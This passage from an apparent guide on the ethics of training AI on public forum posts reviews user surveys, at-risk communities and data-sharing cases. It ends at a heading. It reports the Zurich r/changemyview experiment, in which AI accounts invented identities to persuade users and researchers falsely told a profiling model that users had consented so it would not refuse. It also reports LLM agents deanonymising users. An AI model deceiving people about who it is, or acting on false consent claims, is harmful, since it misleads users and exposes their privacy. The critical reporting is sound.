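The wording probably affected the answers too. Before asking for opinions, Fiesler and Proferes explained that researchers study how people communicate within groups or whether tweets predict the stock market. These mild examples may have made respondents more comfortable. Fiesler and Proferes also said that in most cases the people whose tweets are used "are never told", which may have made respondents think more about notification. The sample was small, almost entirely American and fairly young. Within it, comfort did not vary significantly with age, gender, education or how much people tweeted, so these results give a team no reason to assume that young or prolific posters don't care.

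### Changing several details at once

Factorial vignettes come closer to a real decision. The researcher writes a scenario with several slots, and software fills each slot at random from a list. Each respondent rates dozens of these scenarios. Because the details vary independently, a statistical model can estimate how much each one affects the ratings. Respondents also find it harder to guess which detail the researcher is testing.

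Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton used this method on 350 American Facebook users in 2019 and published the results in 2021. Each person rated 35 scenarios. Six details varied between scenarios: the researcher's field, the type of content, the extent of the dataset, the purpose, whether humans or computers did the analysis, and what the researchers told the user. A scenario might describe psychology researchers who collect the respondent's status updates to assess mental health, use computers to analyse everything the respondent has shared on Facebook, and never notify the respondent. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the use was appropriate and, separately, that it would concern them.

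Ratings depended most on whether and when researchers told users about the study. Compared with telling users afterwards, asking for consent beforehand raised ratings of appropriateness by 2.6 points and lowered concern by 2.2, while never telling them lowered appropriateness by 1.8 points and raised concern by 1.5. (The published table appears to swap the raw averages for asking first and telling afterwards, which contradict the model's estimates.) Among the types of content, posts about sexual habits or preferences had the largest effect, lowering appropriateness by 2.6 points compared with posts about food.

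These effects are small. Moving from no notice to prior consent raised appropriateness ratings by about 4.4 points out of 100, and the typical scenario scored in the mid-40s. The method tends to produce small effects because each estimate averages over every combination of the other details, including some strange ones. Even so, consent did not make people welcome a use they disliked.

Respondents rated data collection by technology companies as no less appropriate than collection by most university departments. Technology companies had an average appropriateness score of 43.6, against 46.2 for health science, and the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for the other details of the scenarios. Computer science, psychology and gender studies all scored significantly below health science. These ratings are weak evidence of how respondents would judge a company that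 copies their posts to build a product, because the scenarios described "researchers" at technology companies who were collecting data for a study.

The purpose of the research affected how concerned respondents were, but not how appropriate they thought it was. Their concern was 1.4 to 1.7 points higher when researchers were analysing their network of friends, predicting behaviour or assessing mental health than when researchers were improving the user experience. Users may be more relaxed about data used to run a service they already use. An outside developer who trains a chatbot on a forum can't rely on that attitude, because the forum's members may never use the chatbot.

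The Facebook scenarios contradict the Twitter survey on one point. When Fiesler and Proferes asked directly, 37% were uncomfortable with a human researcher reading their tweet and only 17% with a computer program analysing it. In the Facebook scenarios, the same distinction made almost no difference. The platforms differ, but people probably also attach importance to a detail when a question singles it out and overlook it in a fuller description. Developers often say that no human reads the posts they train on, but this may reassure people less than their answers to a direct question would suggest.

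### Reddit users, votes and comment histories

In September 2020, Gilbert and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 400 users each of Reddit, Instagram and dating apps. The Reddit results are the most relevant here because so many preference datasets come from Reddit. Consent had a much larger effect there than on Facebook. Reddit users rated scenarios with prior consent at 62.2 for appropriateness and 56.3 for concern. They rated scenarios in which researchers never notified users at 51.2 for appropriateness and 66.9 for concern.

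The 403 Reddit users also rated the types of data that developers use for different kinds of training.

| Data or purpose | Concern | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| Posts from throwaway accounts | 60.7 | 58.1 |
| Posts on sensitive topics | 61.4 | 56.7 |
| Full comment history | 63.7 | 53.8 |
| Direct messages | 66.0 | 52.9 |
| Combating online harassment | 58.5 | 62.9 |
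| Assessing mental health | 64.1 | 55.4 |
| Predicting sexuality or sexual preferences | 66.7 | 49.4 |

The table shows that respondents were less concerned about votes than about full comment histories, but this doesn't necessarily mean they would find preference training more acceptable than persona training. The finding about histories is more useful because it agrees with what Twitter users said four years earlier. The finding about votes needs more care because respondents were probably thinking about how little a vote reveals about the voter, and nobody had told them that votes could teach a chatbot which advice to give. A Reddit user might not mind a researcher counting upvotes but still object to a company using them to decide how a model handles family disputes.

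The average scenario on Reddit scored above 50 on both scales, so people tended to agree both that a use was appropriate and that it concerned them. They may have been ambivalent, or they may have agreed with whatever statement they saw. A team that asked only one of the two questions could have reported broad acceptance or broad worry, depending on which one it asked.

Expectations also varied by platform. Reddit and Instagram users found predicting sexuality among the most alarming purposes, but dating-app users, who often state their sexuality openly, did not rate it as significantly worse than assessing mental health. A survey of one site's users is therefore weak evidence of what another site's users would accept.

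### What people say about AI training

These surveys asked about research and took place before ChatGPT made training data a public issue. In ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* (2024), Gilbert said that most people "just have no idea that their data is being used". That year, Brazil's data protection authority acted to stop Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. Meta replied that it had been more transparent than many companies that train AI on public content.

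A year later, the privacy campaign group noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to poll a representative sample of 1,000 Meta users in Germany about the company's plan to train AI on European users' data. Of those polled, 73% had heard of the plan, but only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for it (10% of men and 4% of women). Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among respondents aged 16 to 30, just 21% remembered Meta informing them.

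The client, noyb, had a stake in the result. It had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action. Meta was relying on legitimate interests, a ground in European law for using personal data without consent, and whether that ground holds depends partly on what users reasonably expect. The poll's headline figure counts people who want Meta to train on their posts, so it doesn't separate those who object from those who don't care. A poll that asked who minded could have given a less striking result. The figure does show that hardly anyone was keen, which makes it difficult for a company to say that it is giving users what they want.

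The group's larger claims are weaker. It inferred that fewer than half of users saw Meta's warnings, but the poll measured how many remembered them. It also applied the German figures to the whole European Union to estimate that 68.5 million people had never heard of the plan. Awareness may differ considerably between countries, and the estimate doesn't match the group's own figures, since 27% of the 274 million users it cites would be 74 million.

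Researchers can also use vignettes to ask people about AI training. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 scenarios each about someone sharing their chatbot conversations. "Training future AI models" was one of eight purposes, which also included fighting terrorism, personalising advertising and studying the risks of AI. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6 out of 100, and the average concern rating was 67.3.

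The purpose of collecting conversations made no detectable difference to how appropriate respondents found it. They rated training future models 0.4 points less appropriate than improving the user experience, with a margin of error of just over two points either way. Whether a hospital, a university or a big technology company received the data also made no detectable difference. But respondents rated collecting conversations without informing people 4.2 points less appropriate than asking first, and leaving in personally identifying information lowered the rating by another 2.0 points. They rated telling people about the collection about as highly as asking them, whereas in the Facebook and Reddit surveys asking first had rated clearly higher than telling people afterwards.

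The survey doesn't show that people are indifferent to what a model learns. Chatbot conversations are private, and 82% of respondents called them sensitive, a larger share than for social media posts. People who dislike any sharing of private conversations may not distinguish much between reasons for it. The survey also described the purpose in only four words, "training future AI models," which could mean teaching a model better grammar or teaching it when to side against a relative. Tran and colleagues did not ask respondents to tell these apart.

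Interviews can show how people reason about such differences. Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Mastodon or Bluesky between June and August 2026 for *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026). Both are decentralised social networks, where many people, rather than one company, control things like hosting and moderation. News coverage often describes their users as simply hostile to AI. Earlier that year, Bluesky's developers released an AI tool for building custom feeds, and its account became the second most blocked on the network, which gave that description some support.

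The interview participants' views were more conditional. The researchers presented seven possible uses of generative AI, such as shortening a post or summarising a feed. None involved training on users' posts, but some participants raised training data themselves, usually as one of the technology's social harms. One said that an equitable way to get consent and pay for training data could change some of their opinions. The same participant complained that developers build tools without considering what people on these networks want. Others cared more about who controlled the system, and preferred a model running on a community's own equipment to one run by a large company.

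A developer can't infer how common these views are from twenty volunteers, twelve of whom had technical experience with these platforms. But the volunteers raised conditions worth testing in a larger survey, including who will own the model and where it will run.

People also complain about AI training on their data when no researcher has asked them about it. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used an AI model to find and sort about 575,000 Reddit posts on harms from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. One of their 47 subcategories covers training on people's data without consent. Its posts express "horror" at discovering the practice and describe opt-out settings that are hard to find or that reset after an update. They show that some people who learned of the practice tried to stop it and had trouble doing so, but they can't show what share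 of Reddit users object, because Rowe and colleagues selected posts about harm.

No one seems to have published a survey on whether people accept developers using their posts, replies or votes to shape what a model recommends, condemns or refuses. Existing work covers research in general, AI training in general and the sharing of private chats. Guessing people's views would be unsafe, because members of an advice forum, for example, might be glad that their collective experience reaches more people, or might resent a company turning advice meant for one person into a general rule.

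### The argument that a public post is permission enough

A good defence of harvesting relies on people's choice to post publicly, as well as on the fact that anyone can read their posts. Twitter users could protect their accounts, and Facebook users could restrict a post to friends. Those who chose the public setting knew that strangers would read what they wrote. In its privacy policy in 2017, Twitter named universities and market research firms among the organisations that received public information, and told users to think carefully about what they made public. One of Fiesler and Proferes's respondents accepted this: "If I didn't want people to know, I wouldn't post it."

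Defenders of using these posts can also cite the survey. Only 13.8% of those Twitter users would have refused a researcher outright, and more than half were comfortable with having their tweet analysed along with millions of others, which is how posts are used in most training. A rule against every unexpected use would also hinder search engines, archives and historians. Anyone who has posted publicly since Meta's plans made the news has had a fair chance to learn that companies train on public posts.

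Much of this is persuasive for recent posts and modest uses. It is less persuasive for the woman on the forum, because she could get answers from strangers only by posting publicly. Neither a single choice between "public" and "private" nor a policy that few people read can show that she welcomed readers but had no view on developers. Twitter's policy mentioned organisations that analyse public information for "trends and insights", but even a careful reader in 2017 is unlikely to have thought this included teaching a machine to give advice.

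The survey results also support the defence less than they seem to. The people who were comfortable with large-scale analysis came from the same sample in which two-thirds were uncomfortable if nobody told them. A developer who relies on the first result also has to account for the second. Search engines are a poor comparison too, because they lead readers back to the thread, where they can see who replied, who disagreed and what the writer has since deleted. A trained model gives the forum's conclusion without that context.

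Publicity about AI training makes it harder for people to claim they didn't know about it, but this doesn't apply to posts from 2012. People who know about the training also haven't necessarily agreed to it. The interview study *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes the "reluctant data contributor", someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they were informed and had the chance. Its examples include volunteers who help run online communities. They knew companies were training on their work but felt powerless to prevent it, so continuing to moderate a forum they cared about did not amount to consent.

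A developer may have a better case that a particular use needs no permission than that the posters gave it. Rowe and colleagues took this approach when they analysed public Reddit posts without asking the writers. They stated that public availability does not amount to implicit consent, and justified the work by its low risk and their precautions, which included paraphrasing every example and releasing summaries instead of the original posts. To argue this way, a developer has to explain the risks and safeguards of a specific project, which they could avoid doing by claiming that posters had already agreed.

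### What people say and what they do

People who say in surveys that they value privacy often behave as if they didn't. In Tran and colleagues' sample, respondents on average doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice and 35% had discussed their finances with it. A sceptic could say that this behaviour shows what people accept better than their survey answers do, because they give up nothing by saying they value privacy.

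The behaviour has another explanation. Someone who tells a chatbot about a symptom wants help with it, and may judge that the help is worth the risk. That decision is weak evidence of whether they would approve of a further use that doesn't benefit them, and the same is true of forum posters. Behaviour is good evidence about a particular use only when people know about that use and can refuse it without losing what they came for. Harvesting has seldom met either condition.

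Surveys have a related weakness, since any method of recruiting people to say how they feel about research will miss those who dislike taking part in it, as Fiesler and Proferes pointed out. The Facebook sample was 76% women, and the Facebook, Reddit and chatbot studies surveyed only Americans. None of these samples was designed to reach people who had abandoned their accounts but whose posts are still in the archives. A survey also records what people think when they answer it. The woman may have grown used to AI since she posted, or become more wary of it, but neither change affects what she had reason to expect when she wrote.

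Because of these weaknesses, the exact percentages deserve little weight, especially for a different platform or year. The preference for being told or asked is much more reliable, because it appeared in studies of Twitter, Facebook, Reddit, Instagram, dating apps and ChatGPT, whether researchers used direct questions or vignettes. A developer who proposes to tell nobody is going against the most consistent result in this research.

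### How a team can find out for itself

A team can do a useful check in a few weeks, and it should start by reading the forum and its rules. The rules may forbid copying, surveys or research, and older versions show what members could rely on when they posted. Gilbert and colleagues recommend spending time on a platform to learn its norms and examining how its features shape what people expect. Disappearing posts suggest members don't expect a permanent record. Heavy use of throwaway accounts suggests they want to keep some posts separate from the rest of their history, and a persona dataset could undo that separation.

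The team should next survey a sample of the people who posted, after clearing the survey with the moderators. The sample should include occasional posters and, where the team can reach them, former members, since regulars are the easiest to find and may be the most attached to the forum. If the sample is close to random, about 200 answers give a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points, which is enough to tell broad acceptance from broad objection but not to settle a close result. The team should ask all four questions, about knowledge, permission, comfort and willingness, and should avoid describing the project in flattering terms.

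The survey should then vary the purpose while holding everything else fixed, because this is what earlier surveys leave out. For the family forum, every respondent could read that a company has copied ten years of public threads, removed the usernames and told members afterwards. The last sentence would differ at random:

- The company uses the threads to teach a chatbot to write more natural English.
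- It uses the votes to teach a chatbot which advice to give strangers about family disputes.
- It uses one member's posts to create a chatbot character that sounds like that member.
- It uses the threads to teach a chatbot to recognise signs that someone is exploiting an elderly relative.

If the ratings barely differ, the team can concentrate on how it informs people and asks their permission. If members accept the first and last uses but reject the advice and the character, a general notice about "AI training" would hide the uses they object to. A second round could vary who owns the model, or replace notice after the use with a request before it.

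Before sending the survey, the team should write down which results would make it change or drop the project. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away an unwelcome answer. Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton caution that users' judgements show what users expect but do not by themselves determine what is right. Even if 80% of a forum's members are comfortable with a use, the team still has to decide what it owes the other 20%, who may have the most to lose.

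## Identify the communities that need more protection

A survey of a forum can miss the people with the most to lose, but in some communities most members have a lot to lose. The same collection script exposes members of a self-harm forum to dangers that members of a bread-baking forum hardly need to think about. A team should look for signs of higher risk before it collects anything, because it can't easily take back an archive once others have copied it.

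### Five signs of higher risk

Sensitive disclosures are the easiest sign to spot. People can lose a job or a relationship because of what they post about illness, sexuality, abuse or crime, and European law gives extra protection to some of these subjects, such as health and sexuality. The team should read a sample of threads rather than rely on the forum's name, because people also talk about suicide on gaming forums.

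Communities that include minors carry more risk because children are worse than adults at foreseeing how a post could affect them in ten years. Children also often can't give valid consent on their own.

Exposure would do more damage to people who face greater stigma or legal danger. A post about a same-sex relationship may be harmless to its author in Amsterdam but could lead to prosecution in Kampala.

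Members of small communities are easier to identify, since a town and a diagnosis may fit only one person out of 200. What a model learns from a small community is also more personal, because a model trained on the posts of forty regulars learns something close to their individual opinions.

Some communities also post where anyone can read but rely on outsiders having no reason to look. Harvesting their posts removes that protection, even though it bypasses no access controls.

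The table applies these signs to three kinds of community, with the family forum for comparison.

| Community | Sensitive disclosure | Minors | Stigma or legal danger | Small size | Relies on being overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating-disorder and suicide support | Very high | Likely | Strong stigma; attempted suicide is a crime in some countries | Varies | Often |
| LGBTQ and fan fiction | High | Some | Depends on country and family | Often, within one circle of fans | Strongly |
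| Teenagers' forums | Mixed | Most members | Mainly from family and school | Seldom | Yes, by parents and teachers |
| Family advice | Medium to high | Few | Usually low | Seldom | By relatives |

Adding the signs up into a score would be a mistake, because a single sign can be enough to show that a community needs more protection. The subreddit r/teenagers is very large, but its size doesn't protect a fifteen-year-old whose classmate recognises a post.

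Communities that share fan fiction, meaning stories that fans write about existing characters, also need more protection. Many of the writers are LGBTQ, and some are open about this with their readers but not with their parents. For *Ethical and Privacy Considerations for Research Using Online Fandom Data*, Dym and Fiesler (2020) interviewed and surveyed fans about the use of their public posts. Many fans worry that researchers or journalists will put their work in front of the wrong audience, which could lead to harassment from inside or outside the community. In *Privacy Norms of Transformative Fandom*, Marsh and Lerner analysed more than 250,000 words of essays by fans about how they expect others to treat their work. They describe the community's norms as highly developed, so a developer can hardly claim that no norm covers the harvesting of fan fiction.

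Teenagers post things on public forums that the adults closest to them don't know. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) drew on over 3.2 million posts from a public Reddit archive, covering two forums for teenagers and six for parents. An AI model picked out 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions. Among these, 27% of the teenagers' posts mentioned emotional support as a benefit, compared with only 5% of the parents'. The research may help parents, but it also shows how much a teenager can disclose on a public forum while keeping it from the family. A developer who trains a persona on such posts would be using what teenagers had kept from the parents who would normally have to consent for them.

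### How a sentence leads back to its author

If a researcher quotes one sentence from the woman's post about her brother, or a chatbot that has memorised the sentence repeats it to a stranger, a reader can paste it into a search engine and find the original thread. The thread shows her username, which leads to everything else she has posted under it. The developer can't prevent this by removing usernames from the dataset, because the sentence itself identifies her.

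Researchers often paraphrase quotations so that a search won't find the original posts, with mixed success. *Towards Effective Paraphrasing for Information Disguise* (2023) cites an analysis of 19 research reports whose authors said they had heavily disguised their Reddit sources. Searches could still find at least one source in 11 of the reports.

Language models can now identify the person behind an online account without a quotation. The test subjects in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) included 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched the web and named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 incorrectly. Each attempt cost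 between one and four dollars.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users are no longer protected by "practical obscurity", the safety people had because identifying them took too much work. This is serious for communities that rely on being overlooked, but the 67% success rate probably doesn't apply to them. People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, and the researchers say such profiles are easier to identify than most. In a harder test, they split Reddit users' activity between film forums and tried to match the halves. When set to be right 99% of the time, the method found only 2.8% of the matches. For ethical reasons, they did not try to unmask truly pseudonymous Reddit users.

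A careful member of a support forum is much harder to identify than a programmer with a public career, but an AI developer can't tell which members have been careful. Someone may have mentioned her town in 2015, her job in 2018 and her diagnosis last year, and a harvested archive makes it possible to find all three with one search.

### What a model can reveal about a group

A model can harm a group without identifying anyone in it. If it is trained on posts from a forum for people with eating disorders, it can learn which phrases, interests or hours of posting are associated with the illness. Someone else can then run it on the messages of a job applicant who has never visited the forum. The model may classify the applicant correctly, or it may wrongly classify an interest in recipes as a symptom. The applicant could not have opted out, because none of their posts were in the training data.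 One forum member's consent doesn't resolve this problem, because the model can be used to make inferences about anyone who resembles the members.

A model can also reveal a group's private norms to outsiders. Members of some communities use coded words to avoid hostile readers, or share advice about which doctors to trust and what not to tell a parent. These norms protect people partly because outsiders don't know them. A chatbot that has learned them may explain them to a parent, a journalist or the police, even without quoting anyone. Developers have shown that models can learn the norms of particular forums, including eating-disorder communities, but there is less evidence that outsiders use models to uncover those norms. The danger is greatest when a developer builds a model to speak for one named community, because outsiders then know which community to ask about.

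The same ability lets a bot pass as a member of the community. Gerard and Volkova released no bots into the eating-disorder forums they studied, but another team had already put bots with invented life stories into a forum without consulting anyone.

### The University of Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum to measure how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory.

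According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software assigned each suitable new post at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
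- In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on the forum's own past comments, using those that had won a delta.

For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that it would not look automatic.

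Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts answered, because the researchers dropped posts that later disappeared. If people annoyed by a bot were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. The bots were probably more persuasive than the average member, but it is uncertain by how much.

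Sources differ on how many comments the bots made. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that the moderators later released. The Decoder gives a total of 1,783.

Many of the comments described invented personal experiences. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, describing how a 22-year-old woman had "targeted" him at 15. Others wrote as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to classify the archive and found first-person claims to an identity in 42.9% of comments. The researchers who ran the experiment said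 they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so they evidently did not count a false account of rape as harmful.

The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and told it not to worry about privacy. Nobody had asked the users. The researchers probably did this to keep the model from refusing, which would mean that they expected it to object to the lack of consent.

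### The complaint and the university's answer

The university's ethics committee reviewed the study in April 2024, as one of four on reducing political polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and told the moderators only in March 2025, after the experiment had ended.

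The moderators filed a complaint and informed the members on 26 April. In their announcement, CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, they said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" that the committee had approved to personalised ones without returning to it. They asked the university to:

- advise against publication and take whatever steps it could to prevent it
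- investigate how the study had won approval
- apologise publicly
- oversee AI experiments on people more strictly
- require researchers to get moderators' permission before studies that involve interacting with users.

The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that future reviews would involve coordinating with communities. But the university also said that the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators answered that such experiments affect communities as well as individuals. They seem right, because even a member who never encountered a bot now has reason to doubt the next survivor's story. Fiesler and Gilbert, whose surveys of social media users appeared earlier, both condemned the study. Gilbert asks in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on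 Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether the forum can still serve its purpose if people can't trust that they are talking to each other.

Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands". The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee that had seen the danger had no power to stop the study, and the university now distanced itself further. It told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that responsibility lay with the researchers and that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. By its account, nobody at the university was working on the project while the bots were active.

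### Deception and harvesting are separate wrongs

The three conditions make it possible to separate two problems that much of the outcry treated as one, deceiving posters and training on members' writing without their consent. A generic reply used no one's posting history, but it deceived the poster about who was speaking. A community-aligned reply also deceived the poster, and it came from a model trained on arguments that members had written for each other. Labelling every bot would have removed most of the deception, but the researchers would still have trained the model on members' winning arguments without asking them.

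The moderators drew this distinction themselves. They said a study by OpenAI was more ethical because it tested the models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, with no bots among the members. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the team was happy to provide data to researchers, especially those who asked first, but could not accept active manipulation. This was the view of a few moderators about research on a debating forum. It doesn't amount to approval of harvesting conversations for commercial training, and people who argue for fun probably have less at stake than people who are ill.

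A case on r/schizophrenia shows that collecting posts can do harm by itself. In June 2024, a British team published an article in *Current Psychology* on how people experience the diagnosis, using posts from the forum. The researchers had ethical approval, anonymised the posts and deceived nobody. But the forum requires moderators to approve all research, and the team had not contacted them. Members objected, and the researchers later apologised and retracted the article. In Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, a moderator explains that the intrusion was worse because someone who struggles with paranoia finds it hard to speak even semi-anonymously.

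Some readers thought the retraction went too far, since nobody had experimented on the members and the research might have helped others with the diagnosis. That is a fair point about the article's value, but it doesn't excuse the team for ignoring a rule they could have found by reading the forum, when one message to the moderators might have saved the work.

The two wrongs also call for different remedies. Disclosing bots or keeping them out addresses deception. Addressing harvesting requires deciding whose posts a developer may use and for what, which labelling the finished chatbot as AI does not settle.

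### Sharing posts about suicide and mental illness

Researchers who need sensitive posts have found ways to limit who sees them. One of the best-known cases is the University of Maryland's collection of posts by people who had written to a forum for suicidal people, cited earlier as an example of safety training. The university set up a process for deciding who gets access with the American Association of Suicidology, a professional body. Researchers have to apply, explain what they want the data for and accept conditions on its use.

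*SMHD* (2018) describes a similar arrangement for a large collection of Reddit posts related to several mental health conditions. Its creators replaced usernames with random identifiers and published no excerpts. Anyone who wants the data must sign an agreement not to publish any of it, contact or identify the users, or link them to other information. The ban on publishing excerpts addresses the risk that someone could identify a user by searching for a quotation.

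These controls reduce exposure, but they don't involve the writers. Research agreements also need extra terms if the data will be used to train a chatbot, because a model may go on repeating parts of a file after the project ends and the researcher deletes it. The agreement should specify whether anyone may release the model, whether it may generate text, and who will test it for memorised passages.

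Another approach is to share links instead of posts. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) dropped every community that had since gone private or that Reddit had banned or quarantined, and released only the posts' addresses and the researchers' labels. Anyone who wants the text has to download it from Reddit, where posts deleted by their authors are no longer available. This respects an author's change of mind much better than a fixed copy does. For a suicide forum, however, a public list of addresses marked "severe risk" would lead readers straight to the people it describes, so the links would need the same access controls as the posts.

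### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Formal consent may not be enough for people in distress, as a case involving private conversations shows. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people who are suicidal or otherwise in crisis. In 2018 it helped to found Loris, a company that sold software to help customer service staff write more empathetic replies. The charity owned part of Loris and shared anonymised conversation data with the company.

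Unlike most forum users, these people had formally agreed. When someone first wrote in, an automatic message linked to the terms of service and explained that continuing meant accepting them. The terms disclosed that the charity might share data. The charity also argued that it had removed identifying details and that income from Loris could help pay for its work.

Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and critics asked how someone contemplating suicide could be expected to read a long legal document before asking for help. Within days, the charity stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete the data it had. The researcher danah boyd, who had co-written the paper on context collapse and sat on the charity's board, said publicly that sharing the data had been wrong.

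The agreement did not meet the Belmont Report's standards of comprehension and voluntariness, because people in crisis were unlikely to read the terms and refusing them meant giving up help. Anonymity did not resolve the complaint, because many critics objected to the purpose for which the messages were used. Someone who would gladly let the charity use her messages to learn how to help the next caller might not want a company to use them to calm angry customers.

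Unlike Crisis Text Line's texters, posters on a public suicide forum knew strangers could read what they wrote, which favours the developer. But they posted there to get help, which is also why the texters continued. The forum's terms of service therefore deserve no more weight than Crisis Text Line's did.

### The cost of leaving people out

Excluding these communities' posts to protect them may also harm them. If developers leave out eating-disorder forums, LGBTQ writing and teenagers' posts, their models may be worse at interpreting and answering what people in these communities write. A chatbot might treat an ordinary account of a gender transition as sexual content, or give a suicidal teenager a generic, impersonal answer. People who turn to a chatbot because they are too ashamed to ask a doctor could then get worse answers.

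There is some evidence that careless exclusion can make a model serve people worse. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large training set from which developers had removed web pages containing words on a blocklist. They found that the filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including harmless pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people. The same year, Xu and colleagues found that common methods of making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. Both studies concern crude filters based on the words in a text, and neither tested the exclusion of a forum whose members had not consented.

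The eating-disorder experiment addresses the question more directly. Judges, who scored relevance and authenticity but not safety, preferred the model trained on each community's posts to the unmodified one in 72% to 76% of comparisons. That fell to 64% to 66% when Gerard and Volkova gave the unmodified model a few of the community's posts as examples, so some of the benefit was available from far fewer posts. The models had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading assistant of 2026 would perform without the data.

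The Zurich results even suggest the opposite, since replies from the model trained on the forum's comments won deltas about half as often as the generic replies. The comparison is imperfect, because the generic replies came from a mixture of three models and a persuasive reply doesn't necessarily serve people well. Still, a developer can't assume that a community's posts will improve a capable model. Anyone who argues that harvesting is necessary should test the model with and without the posts, on a task that the community's members say matters.

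How much a team stands to lose also depends on when it raises the question. In the University of Groningen's *Researcher*, a hypothetical teaching case, a developer has spent two years training a model on public YouTube videos to help people with speech disorders. The developer then realises that several people in the videos never expected this use. Deleting their data would delay the project by two years and lose its funding. The choice is painful by then, but much of the loss comes from having asked so late.

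Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, reject the choice between taking a community's data and ignoring its needs. Citing the events on r/changemyview, they argue that members should help design, test and correct a model as partners. This would address the worry that models serve these communities poorly better than an archive could, because members could object when the model got them wrong. The proposal is untested, however, and the few tired volunteers who run a suicide forum may not have the energy for it.

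### Exclude, restrict, paraphrase or ask

A developer building a general assistant should usually exclude these communities, because one support forum adds very little to the model and including it puts the forum's members at serious risk. The team also has to check ready-made datasets for these forums, and it should drop any communities that have gone private since the data was collected. It should exclude particular forums but keep other writing on the same subjects, such as published memoirs and advice from charities, to avoid the damage that crude filters did.

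Restricted access makes more sense when a project has a strong safety purpose and needs the real language of people in distress, as a system for recognising suicidal messages does. The developer can keep the posts on controlled machines, have outsiders review each use, and train a detector that outputs only a rating, so it can't reproduce the posts. This still uses people's posts without their agreement, so the developer should have to show that donated or specially written examples would not be good enough.

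Paraphrasing is useful for examples in papers, test sets and public demonstrations because it shows what kind of message a model handles without giving readers a sentence to search for. Before publication, the team should run each paraphrase through a search engine and remove details such as a rare job or an unusual date. Paraphrasing training data protects a group less, because a model can learn the group's norms from reworded posts almost as well as from the originals. It may also remove the slang or hesitation that made a post informative.

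Asking moderators first is the right choice when the project depends on one community's character, such as building a persona that sounds like a member or training a model on the forum's preferences. Forums such as r/schizophrenia already require this. Moderators know about dangers that an outsider would miss, and they may suggest a safer version of the project. But asking takes time, and moderators can't speak for every member who has left or for the parents of teenagers. They may also say no, as r/changemyview's moderators would have if asked. The team can then leave the forum out or propose something different, but it can't collect the posts anyway on the grounds that nobody objected.

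## Check what the platform can permit on its users' behalf

If a forum's moderators turn a developer away, the developer may still be able to buy the same posts from the company that runs the site. When the woman with the family quarrel opened her account, she accepted terms that gave the platform a licence (legal permission) to use what she wrote. The platform relies on that licence when it signs a contract allowing an AI developer to use her posts, although nobody has contacted her.

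A platform can give a developer only the permissions it has. It controls its own servers, so it can decide who may collect data from them. It can also pass on the right to copy a user's text if her licence allows that. But if she never agreed that a verdict on her family could be used to teach a model how to advise strangers, the platform has no such agreement to pass on. A reviewer therefore has to compare the developer's contract with what users accepted.

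### What Reddit's users accept

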